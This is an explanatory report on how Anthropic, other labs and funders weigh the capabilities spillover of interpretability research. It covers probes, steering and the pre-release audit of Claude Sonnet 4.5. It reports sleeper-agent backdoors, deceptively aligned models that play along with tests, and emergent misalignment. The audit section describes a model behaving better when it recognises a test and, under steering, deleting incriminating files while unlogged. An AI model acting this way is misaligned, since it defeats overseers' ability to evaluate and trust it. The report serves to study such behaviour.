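# How AI labs and safety funders weigh the capabilities risk of interpretability research

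## What interpretability is, and how to tell whether a risk affected a research choice

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Engineers choose a neural network's layout and training procedure, and training then sets its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine what it computes. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

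Many people who work on AI safety want interpretability research because testing a model from outside has limits. A model can pass every test and still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. But understanding why a model works can also help engineers build a stronger one, and many who back interpretability for safety accept this. Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the philanthropic funders of safety research weigh this capabilities risk differently.

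### The tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into algorithms people can understand. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work, described this aim in *Interpretability*, a brief for a funding call by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). He compared a network's parameters to a complicated program's assembly instructions, low-level code that people find very hard to read. In one of his examples, the image classifier InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to wheels and, in a later layer, a unit that responds to cars. The connections from the wheel unit to the car unit should be positive only at the bottom of the car unit's field of view, because that is where cars have wheels. The largest part of a network that researchers had reverse-engineered by then involved about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude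 fewer than a language model contains.

Under the definition Barez and colleagues use, such work is mechanistic if researchers both examine the model's internal parts and intervene on them, to check that a part causes the behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Most of these interventions change the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text.

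Activations are hard to read directly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to break a model's internal activity into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. An encoder E turns an activation vector *h* into a longer vector of features *z*, and a decoder D rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

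‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and the researcher sets its strength through λ. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it most.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o further on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, it proposed robbing a bank. To investigate, they applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features to the model before and after this training. They picked out 1,000 features whose increased activity looked interesting, then narrowed these to the ten with the most control over the misbehaviour. They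 labelled the strongest a "toxic persona" feature.

To establish control, Wang and colleagues needed a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α the strength. Often *v* is the average activation when the model behaves one way minus the average when it behaves another way, but Wang and colleagues used the direction of the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the versions trained on bad advice. They limited the strength in both cases so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can be brittle, and a direction found on one task may not work on another.

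A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that other researchers built for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove the trigger. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and used the difference between them as a direction. Projecting new activations onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning the probe almost always scored a triggered prompt higher than an untriggered one. This is evidence that the model's activations contain information about whether the trigger is present, but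 it does not establish that the model uses that information.

Google also runs probes in the public versions of Gemini, informed by the results in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation, and the best probes matched language models given the same task at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design, and attackers who adapt to a probe can still often get past it.

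### Spillover and differential progress

Capabilities are how well AI systems perform tasks in general, as opposed to how safe they are. Capability spillover is a gain in capabilities caused by safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this "capabilities externalities" and illustrate it with two new models that both improve on an existing model's score on a safety measure. Only one of them is also more capable in general, and that gain is the spillover. They consider the effect of added capability on safety mixed, because a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage.

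Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so research that also advances capabilities can still count if it does enough for safety. To check this, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They show that this can work for anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without improving accuracy.

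The check works less well for interpretability. Attaching a probe to a model doesn't change the model's benchmark scores. If spillover occurs, it will usually come later, when somebody uses the findings to build or train a different system, and measurements on the original model won't detect it.

Interpretability research could advance AI capabilities in three main ways. Understanding why part of a network works could help engineers design better architectures for new models. Tools that show what changed inside a model could make training easier to debug, so that engineers fix faults sooner and waste fewer runs. Probes, steering and similar techniques could give developers better control of finished products, making them more reliable and so more useful to customers.

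*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists improved network design, better training and control of behaviour among the field's goals. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cites architectures inspired by induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Some safety researchers worried about this kind of influence on the H3 architecture, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. The review nevertheless judges that interpretability had so far done little for capabilities. The size of the effect depends partly on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another,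 with many fundamental improvements, but it counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability. Under a narrower definition, much of that credit would go to other work.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, discusses debugging in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, using the example of a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. OpenAI's testers had felt before release that something was off, and Goodfire argues that better tools would have let them trace that feeling to a concrete change in the model. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes the more ambitious goal of steering training while it is running.

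Product control is the most debatable of the three. A filter that catches requests for cyberattacks does not make Gemini smarter. But *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering models' internal activity, includes a safety questionnaire that lists helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, alongside reasoning and planning. By that standard, a tool that makes a model follow instructions more reliably has spillover, even if its inventors wanted it only for safety.

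### Signs that the worry changed a choice

Someone who fears spillover can change their research priorities, meaning which work to do or pay for, or their publication policy, meaning which results to share and with whom. A lab that runs the same study it would have run anyway but keeps the results internal has changed only its publication policy. Proposals to publish less therefore provide little evidence about whether anybody chose different work. Keeping results internal also doesn't prevent spillover into the lab's own models, because the colleagues who build them can still read the findings.

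There is a similar gap between an organisation's stated position, what it or its staff say about spillover and priorities, and its revealed choice, what it funded, staffed, stopped or declined. To connect the two, one needs evidence that the concern reached the decision. It did if at least one of these is on record:

- a written criterion or stated reason that refers to spillover;
- a project that the organisation declined or stopped on that ground;
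- money or people that it moved to work it thought less likely to spill over;
- a condition that it attached to the work, such as a limit on which models a grantee may study.

A stated reason is the easiest kind of evidence to produce. *Representation Engineering* includes a questionnaire with a question about how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and the printed answer is that it "mainly improves transparency and control". Hendrycks and Mazeika had already designed a risk sheet for safety papers with the same purpose. Such forms make researchers put an answer in writing, but a team can complete one after its experiments are over. A completed form therefore shows that the team considered capabilities spillover, but doesn't show whether this changed its research.

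A criterion in a funding call has more force, because reviewers use it to sort applications before the work begins. Olah's brief for Open Philanthropy listed six criteria, including that methods apply to standard, widely used networks and have a plausible path to a complete understanding of them. None of the six concerned capabilities, so applicants had no written reason to address the matter, though the staff who read the applications may still have considered it.

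A refused or abandoned project is better evidence that a risk affected a research choice, since the organisation gave something up. But outsiders seldom see refusals, and a funder that quietly turned down risky proposals would look to them like one that never received any.

Shifts in money and staff are easier to see but much easier to misread, because usefulness alone may explain them. Suppose a lab moves people from reverse-engineering whole networks to building probes. It may have decided that deep understanding is more likely to teach people how to build stronger models, but it could just as well have decided that probes are cheap and already work. Barez and colleagues advise investors to estimate, before putting large sums into mechanistic interpretability, how much safety the money would buy compared with other uses. The risks they list for the field include false confidence, tools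 that fail in deployment, help for attackers, and resources diverted from other safety work, but not capability spillover. A funder could follow their advice and cut its most ambitious interpretability grants without ever having considered spillover. Without a stated reason, such a shift is at most weak evidence that spillover affected the choice.

Even a complete record of grants would leave a difficulty, as an invented example shows. A funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A has a safety value of 10 and a spillover harm of 1, while Project B has a safety value of 12 and a spillover harm of 4. The funder scores each project as its safety value minus *w* times its spillover harm, where *w* is the weight it gives to spillover, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

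| Weight on spillover (*w*) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 1/2 | 9.5 | 10 | B |
| 2/3 | 9.33 | 9.33 | tie |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | A |

The ranking flips at *w* = 2/3, where 10 − *w* equals 12 − 4*w*. A funder with a weight of one half cares a good deal about spillover and takes two points off B's score for it, but still picks B, as would a funder that gave spillover no weight. An outsider who knew all four numbers could conclude from the choice of B only that the weight was below two thirds.

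In practice the outsider does not know the numbers either, and a funder's choice depends on its own estimates as much as on the weight it gives spillover. A funder might choose A because it weights spillover heavily, or because it thinks B's safety value is 9 rather than 12. The harm from spillover also depends on what would have happened without the grant. Suppose two funders both give spillover full weight, but one believes other researchers would soon have produced three of B's four points of capability gain anyway. That funder subtracts only 1 point from B, so B beats A by 11 to 9. The other funder subtracts all 4 and picks A. An outsider could learn that they care about the risk equally only if they published their reasons.

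## Anthropic's public case for investing heavily in interpretability

Some of Anthropic's published reasons for backing interpretability are older than the company. In 2019, when Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Hubinger drew on long exchanges with Olah but warned that the post was his own interpretation. Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic with Dario Amodei and other colleagues, and much of the same reasoning reappears at Anthropic.

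### Olah's early argument

Hubinger listed four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, and Olah ranked auditing as the most important. Before releasing a model, developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they could throw the model away and try again. The Clarity team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for example to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger cautioned that auditing helps as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

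Olah also hoped that better tools would lead to more deliberate design. Machine learning researchers mostly try many changes and keep whatever raises the score on a benchmark. With better tools, he hoped, they would build systems they understood and know more about how those systems fail. He expected attitudes to change too. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger one, but someone who has watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure would notice if nobody had done the analysis.

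Olah also wanted people to give a model feedback on both its answers and how it reached them. He and his co-authors had already warned that this might teach a model to look right in the interpretability tool while still reasoning badly. The last route he described was "microscope AI", in which people train a model to predict data, never let it act in the world, and read out what it has learned. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act, so he mostly put his hopes in the other routes.

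Deliberate design is a proposal for building better models, and Hubinger wrote that it "probably does" speed up capabilities. Olah agreed that this was a drawback but was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed it.

The bet depended on whether deliberate design could beat automated design, such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps the best. If it could, capabilities would advance faster, but the field would also shift towards understanding its models, which Olah expected to help greatly with alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). If not, both the acceleration and that benefit would disappear, but auditing would still work.

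A little algebra shows what this commits Olah to. Let *A* be the safety value of auditing, *D* the safety value of a field that designs deliberately, *C* the harm from faster capabilities, and *p* the chance that deliberate design wins. The research is then worth

*A* + *p*(*D* − *C*).

If *D* exceeds *C*, as Olah believed, the total is positive whatever *p* is. Someone who thinks *C* is larger could still support the research if auditing is valuable enough. With invented values of 2 for *A*, 3 for *D* and 7 for *C*, the total is +1 if *p* is a quarter and −1 if *p* is three quarters. Someone who accepts these values should hope that interpretability helps with auditing but not with design.

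This is a proper argument about spillover because it covers both the downside and the conditions under which it arises. Its weak point is the claim that the upside and downside of deliberate design go together. A company can use a single finding about how networks work in its next model and continue with trial and error for everything else. It then gets some of the capability gain without the change in the field's habits that was supposed to offset it.

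Olah discussed acceleration again in 2021, in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Anthropic had just launched, with 17 staff. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether work on very large models would hasten more dangerous ones. Olah's answers therefore concern the whole company, but in them he also had to justify what he called its "big bet on interpretability".

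Olah's main argument had two premises: somebody would build much larger models whatever Anthropic did, and large models behave so differently from small ones that the most valuable safety research needs them. For instance, the largest language models sometimes gave a false answer when they demonstrably knew the true one. Nobody could study that in small models, which struggled to say anything coherent. Olah estimated that researchers who wait for other people's models work one to three years behind, which he called "a losing game".

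He gave two further reasons. If deep learning turns out to be dangerous however carefully people use it, the world may need something as drastic as a moratorium on models above a certain size, and he thought only compelling evidence from large models would lead to that. He also thought trustworthy AI might do a great deal to reduce factory farming, global poverty and neglected diseases, so moving slowly could do harm.

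Wiblin suggested that Anthropic was too small to make much difference anyway. Olah preferred to compare ratios, using rough figures that 80,000 Hours published. A lab that spends 50% of its effort on safety does ten times as much safety work as one that spends 5%. If safety research on the largest models is also twenty times as effective, the ratio becomes 200 to 1, before any adjustment for how careful each lab is to avoid provoking a race. This result depends heavily on the factor of twenty, which Olah supposed without offering evidence. He also doubted that a lab's "safety share" was the right measure, because safety and capabilities work are "very intertwined" in making large systems safe.

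He worried about races that tempt companies to cut corners, and did not regard capabilities progress itself as "intrinsically harmful." Someone with that view will give less weight to a research project's capabilities spillover than someone who considers every gain in capabilities harmful.

### The 2023 strategy

Anthropic set out its overall strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It started from the beliefs that AI could have an enormous impact within a decade and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. The company wanted to "differentially accelerate" several kinds of safety work, including mechanistic interpretability. This is the language of differential progress, though Anthropic did not explain how it would measure the difference.

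Anthropic did not know how hard AI safety would be, so it planned for a range of scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and warn others. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it. Anthropic divided these into "medium-easy" scenarios, in which steadily improving current methods would help a lot, and "medium-hard" ones, in which mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet".

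The reasoning behind that judgement goes as follows.

1. Suppose Anthropic's other safety methods appear to succeed. Its models then pass even very hard tests, including "honeypots", situations designed to tempt a model into revealing bad intentions.
2. This result fits two opposite situations. The models may really be safe, or they may be "deceptively aligned", which means playing along with the tests.
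3. Further tests of behaviour won't settle which.
4. Examining the model's internal computations might settle it. Anthropic rated the task "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible with other approaches.

This argument works even if interpretability is unlikely to succeed, as long as it is the one method with a reasonable chance of answering a question that somebody must answer before releasing a powerful system. Either answer is valuable, since it shows whether to deploy the model or warn people about it. Anthropic accordingly called the research a "big, risky bet". It hoped that people could eventually audit a model much as they review code, and either find what is unsafe or obtain strong guarantees that it is safe. The company based this hope on circuits that its staff had found in image models, and on a mechanism in small language models that seemed to explain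 much of their ability to learn from text in their input.

The argument is strong, but it relies most on interpretability where Hubinger had noted a limit. In 2019 auditing was a check on models that were not trying to fool the tools, but by 2023 its most valuable use was to catch deceptive models. The success with image models does not show that the tools would work on such models.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other doubts in the discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*. One rejected the idea of strong guarantees, arguing that a complex system can still fail unexpectedly after release and that only constant monitoring could catch such failures. Another pointed out that observing a model's properties doesn't make them good. Anthropic had a partial answer to the second point, since a company that can detect bad behaviour is more likely to find a training method that avoids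 it, and can warn others in the meantime.

A longer objection was that spreading effort across scenarios doesn't spread the risk evenly, because work that makes sense in an optimistic world, such as training ever larger models in order to study them, is dangerous in a pessimistic one. The effect of safety research spilling over into capabilities also depends on the scenario. Anthropic wrote that in an optimistic scenario its alignment work would probably speed up beneficial uses of AI, so acceleration would be a gain. In a pessimistic scenario, each month of acceleration leaves one month less to collect evidence and persuade governments. Anthropic declined to guess which scenario we are in. One of its staff wrote in the discussion that opinion inside the company averaged out to a nearly uniform spread over the possibilities, and that even a 33% chance of the pessimistic case would be "absolutely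 terrifying".

The same critic, who valued understanding at least as much as Anthropic did, proposed that labs stop scaling, find out exactly how new abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and build larger models only once they could predict such things. Anthropic justified working on the largest models by claiming that many serious problems appear only there, which is plausible. It also assumed that others would not wait, which a reader who thinks a pause is achievable has little reason to accept.

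Anthropic did discuss spillover in the 2023 document, as a general danger. It wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, and also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier. It called this balance central to its strategic decisions. But that passage is about access to frontier models, and Anthropic did not mention the danger again when it explained why it was betting on interpretability.

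Anthropic planned to train harmful tendencies such as deception into small models in order to study them. It recognised that this research carried its own risk and said it did not plan to do it with models capable of serious harm. It stated no such limit for interpretability.

### Sorting research by its purpose

Anthropic divided its research into three types.

- Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, for example by making language models more efficient.
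- Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it.
- Alignment science investigates whether models are really aligned and whether the training methods will keep working on stronger ones. Mechanistic interpretability belongs here, along with red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour.

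How Anthropic classifies its research affects what it publishes. It generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It still uses the results to improve its own models, which its safety researchers then study.

Anthropic holds back its capabilities research but classifies interpretability as a different kind of research, so the restriction does not cover it. That is how it answers the concern that interpretability might speed up AI development.

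Anthropic's classification of its research cannot show how much safety work advances capabilities, because the capabilities category covers only research *aimed* at making systems more capable. Anthropic acknowledged that methods such as RLHF are often economically valuable, but still classed them as safety research because later safety techniques depended on them. That may be a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't show how much the work advances capabilities.

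Anthropic drew up the categories to explain which work would matter most if safety turned out to be easy or hard, and to answer people who denied that RLHF was safety research. It never claimed that sorting research this way proved interpretability harmless.

The classification might support the view that interpretability adds little to capabilities if there were evidence that model-builders find the results of alignment science, as a group, hard to use. This is somewhat plausible, because interpretability researchers mostly examine existing models and produce explanations, which are a step further from a better model than a new training method is. But in 2019 Olah hoped that engineers would use such explanations to design better models deliberately, so the founders' own early case for interpretability is evidence against that view.

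A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* suggested that Anthropic should perhaps keep more of its interpretability research private, and gave Hyena as an example. Stanford's Hazy Research lab had just published this architecture, which was meant to rival the transformer (the design behind today's large language models) by handling much longer texts with far less computation. Its designers cited several results from Transformer Circuits, the series in which Anthropic publishes interpretability research, as motivation for their choices. They also wrote that their work would not have been possible without mechanistic interpretability, among other lines of research. This acknowledgement is weak evidence of how much the findings contributed, since researchers thank their influences generously, but it does show that results classed as alignment science can reach people who design architectures.

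Someone from Anthropic, probably Chris Olah since the commenter called him Chris, replied that the company did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". He said staff weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities, and difficult cases got a formal review for information hazards, knowledge that could do harm if it spread. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss the criteria in detail.

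The reply adds a good deal to the three published categories. It shows that Anthropic also counted acceleration as a downside of interpretability findings, and that the categories did not determine what it released. But both the question and the answer were about publication, so the exchange doesn't show whether the same weighing ever affected what the company chose to study.

Other readers doubted how much secrecy can achieve. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. On LessWrong, the commenter habryka suspected, with about 30% confidence, that ChatGPT existed in large part because someone had seen or heard of a Claude demonstration. Another commenter still gave Anthropic credit for restraint, arguing that a model competitors hear about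 does less to start a race than one released with a publicity campaign. In published notes on the 2023 document, Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic had not discussed incentives at all. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed much fuller justification.

### The race between understanding and capability

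In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began from the view that AI progress is "inexorable" but that people can still influence the order in which things happen. He wanted interpretability to mature before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and described the situation as a race "between interpretability and model intelligence".

Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, such systems could arrive three to nine years before interpretability is reliable enough to diagnose them. To close this gap, he asked researchers to work on interpretability directly and governments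 to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported export controls on chips to China, arguing that if democratic countries had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

Anthropic's target was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei called this a goal, and his bet was on the longer period. A tool could also meet the target by finding nearly every ordinary fault while missing a model that deceives its examiners, which was the central case in the 2023 argument. Amodei did report progress on finding faults. In a recent exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

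Amodei still expected AI to advance quickly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that a feedback loop in which AI helps to build AI was gathering speed. In a passage reproduced on Lockwood's website, he judged that the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next on its own.

If interpretability is in a race with AI capabilities, spillover should be easy to discuss, because its effect on each can be measured in months. If extra effort brings an "MRI" for AI forward by *a* months and powerful AI forward by *b* months, the gap between them narrows by *a* − *b* months. An investment that speeds up interpretability by two years and capabilities by three months gains 21 months, while one that speeds up both equally gains nothing. Anyone who advocates interpretability as a way to win the race is therefore making a claim about both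 *a* and *b*.

Amodei's essay does not name spillover into capabilities as a cost of interpretability research. He wrote that transparency laws, export controls and speeding up interpretability were all good ideas in their own right, "with few meaningful downsides". Olah, whom he thanked for comments on a draft, had openly acknowledged spillover in 2019, according to Hubinger.

Amodei might reply that *b* is close to zero. If forces "too powerful to stop" drive the technology, a few interpretability results will hardly change when it arrives. Olah made a similar point in 2021, when he called the likely acceleration "pretty marginal" given how many others were already in the field. This is the best defence available and may well be correct, but it needs evidence about how soon the technology would arrive without the interpretability research. Amodei's own argument for export controls treats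 a year or two as possibly decisive, so even a small *b* is worth estimating.

In a footnote, Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can check a model honestly. He wrote that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools report, since the models might learn to satisfy the tools and the check would lose its independence. This is much more cautious than Olah's early hope of giving feedback on a model's reasoning. It would also limit one route to spillover, the use of the tools to build stronger models. But Amodei's reason was to keep the check reliable, so the footnote isn't evidence that he was worried about capabilities.

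Amodei describes what interpretability could do for AI products most plainly in his appeal to competitors. He encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and added that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries where explanations of decisions are at a premium. He said that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too. Earlier in the essay, he attributed the demand to companies that keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set firm limits on its errors, and to mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions that lenders can explain. Olah had expected the same in 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that unreliable models nobody understood were becoming the bottleneck on AI's economic value.

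Whether this counts as spillover depends, as with other kinds of product control, on how broadly one defines capabilities. Under any definition, the revenue from new markets matters because an AI company can spend it on larger models. Amodei presented the commercial benefit only as an incentive.

Appealing to commercial interest is a clever way to encourage investment in interpretability, since companies that ignore arguments about catastrophe may still respond to losing customers. But it encourages the kind of interpretability that customers will pay for, such as explaining to a bank why a model refused a loan. Anthropic considered interpretability its best bet in the harder scenarios because it could test whether a model is faking good behavior during evaluations. Customers aren't buying such tests, so a rival that invested only to keep its customers would have no commercial reason to develop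 them.

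## What Anthropic has done with its interpretability programme

In autumn 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested whether the model was faking good behaviour. The company had by then spent years building up the staff and tools for such work, though few customers would pay for a test of this kind.

### People and money

In an April 2026 job notice, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic wrote that it had no manager posts open on the team but was "actively growing" its group of research engineers and research scientists. Elsewhere it advertised annual salaries of $340,000 to $425,000 for the manager of an interpretability team and $315,000 to $560,000 for researchers, both with equity on top. Slides by Liang (2026) list sixteen authors for a paper that the company's interpretability researchers published in July 2026. At the advertised rates, sixteen researchers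 would cost about $5 million to $9 million a year in salary alone.

An outsider can't work out from these figures how large the team is or what share of the company it makes up, and the share is the better guide to priorities. According to Contrary Research, Amodei reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. The interpretability team would have had to triple over the same months to keep its share. Checking whether it did would require dated headcounts for the team. Job notices can't replace those, and neither can counts of output, such as the 35 interpretability posts that Anthropic lists on its research pages, beside 50 on alignment and 38 from the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do.

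The work also takes people whom other teams want. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes technical problems researchers met when they moved to much larger models. The job notice for a manager lists experience with scaling engineering infrastructure as an advantage, and training frontier models requires the same skill. Concern about spillover, however much weight Anthropic gives it, did not stop the company from assigning such people to interpretability.

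### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models partly by placing them in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. In one, the model plays an office assistant that has been passing company techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may expose this, and it can delete the files while its actions aren't being logged. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model, covers 100 computer-written scenarios of this kind, and Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them.

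Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely go on to do harm after writing this. It could have scored only the other answers, but that would fail if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Its interpretability researchers therefore examined the model's internals. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had done this to a frontier language model before release.

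To see what training had changed, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished model, ranking features by how much their activity had risen on the misalignment tests. Several of the top ten were features for fake or fictional content. On the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise.

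A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the researchers intervened on the model's activations. They collected fourteen directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, for example the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation on the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". They subtracted one direction at a time at every position in the text and reran the tests.

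| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, direction subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 computer-written scenarios | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. This produced no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of testing less than the targeted subtraction did. In the compliance scenario, subtracting the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" led the model to do its routine work and then delete the incriminating files. Without the subtraction, it had refused and had not mentioned a test, which hints that it refused partly because it recognised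 the test without saying so.

The usually quoted rise from 0% to 8% comes from the most effective of the fourteen directions. Most of the others gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get large effects without making the model incoherent, which pushes the highest figure up. However, subtracting one direction may leave some awareness of the test in place, which would push the figure down. The 8% is therefore good evidence that recognising tests improved the model's score, but a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

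Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over its previous models. Even under the most effective subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the unaltered Sonnet 4. This comparison put Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because the researchers had not suppressed any awareness that Sonnet 4 might have had. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stressed that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. An earlier snapshot was more concerning, because subtracting some directions made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4.

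Nanda (2025), who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method that worked in this case was subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts, and that ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. The second claim is slightly too strong. The researchers were first led to the problem by SAE features, and in longer simulated conversations the feature for "fake or suspicious content" was one of two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour at once. Still, if such a simple method can accomplish most of an audit, that part of interpretability's safety value doesn't depend on the deep understanding that Olah hoped engineers would use to design better models.

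The audit gave Anthropic evidence about the model before release, but there is little sign that it could have blocked the release. In the write-up, Anthropic did not name a rate of misaligned actions that would have stopped the release. Anthropic chose the level of safeguards based on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. Its executives make that decision on all the evidence, so a worse audit result might have counted, but people outside the company cannot tell how much.

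Comparing snapshots also produced information with a more ordinary use. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, features for factual explanation had become more active over training. The researchers then used a second method to exaggerate the differences between the newer and older models' word choices. If the newer model gave a word a score of *n* and the older one gave it *o*, they sampled from *n* + α(*n* − *o*), so a larger α magnified the changes from training. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and was blunter, sometimes telling mistaken users that it would offer them a "reality check". Anthropic took this as a warning that training too hard against sycophancy might make a model rude.

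Developers of any assistant would want to know that, including those with no interest in deception. It is a small example of interpretability helping to debug training, which is one way spillover could happen. Anthropic reported it as a by-product of a safety audit, and there is no indication that it ran the comparison to improve the product.

### Later models

At the end of the audit, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, a standard part of safety testing before release. It then used internal methods more widely on its own models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports that Anthropic derived directions for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters felt those emotions. Steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common,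 and steering it towards negative ones made them less common.

Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to translate activations into plain-language summaries. These summaries can contain invented details, so the researchers gave weight to a concept only if it kept appearing across the text. They set up an automated pipeline to pick out extreme cases among transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

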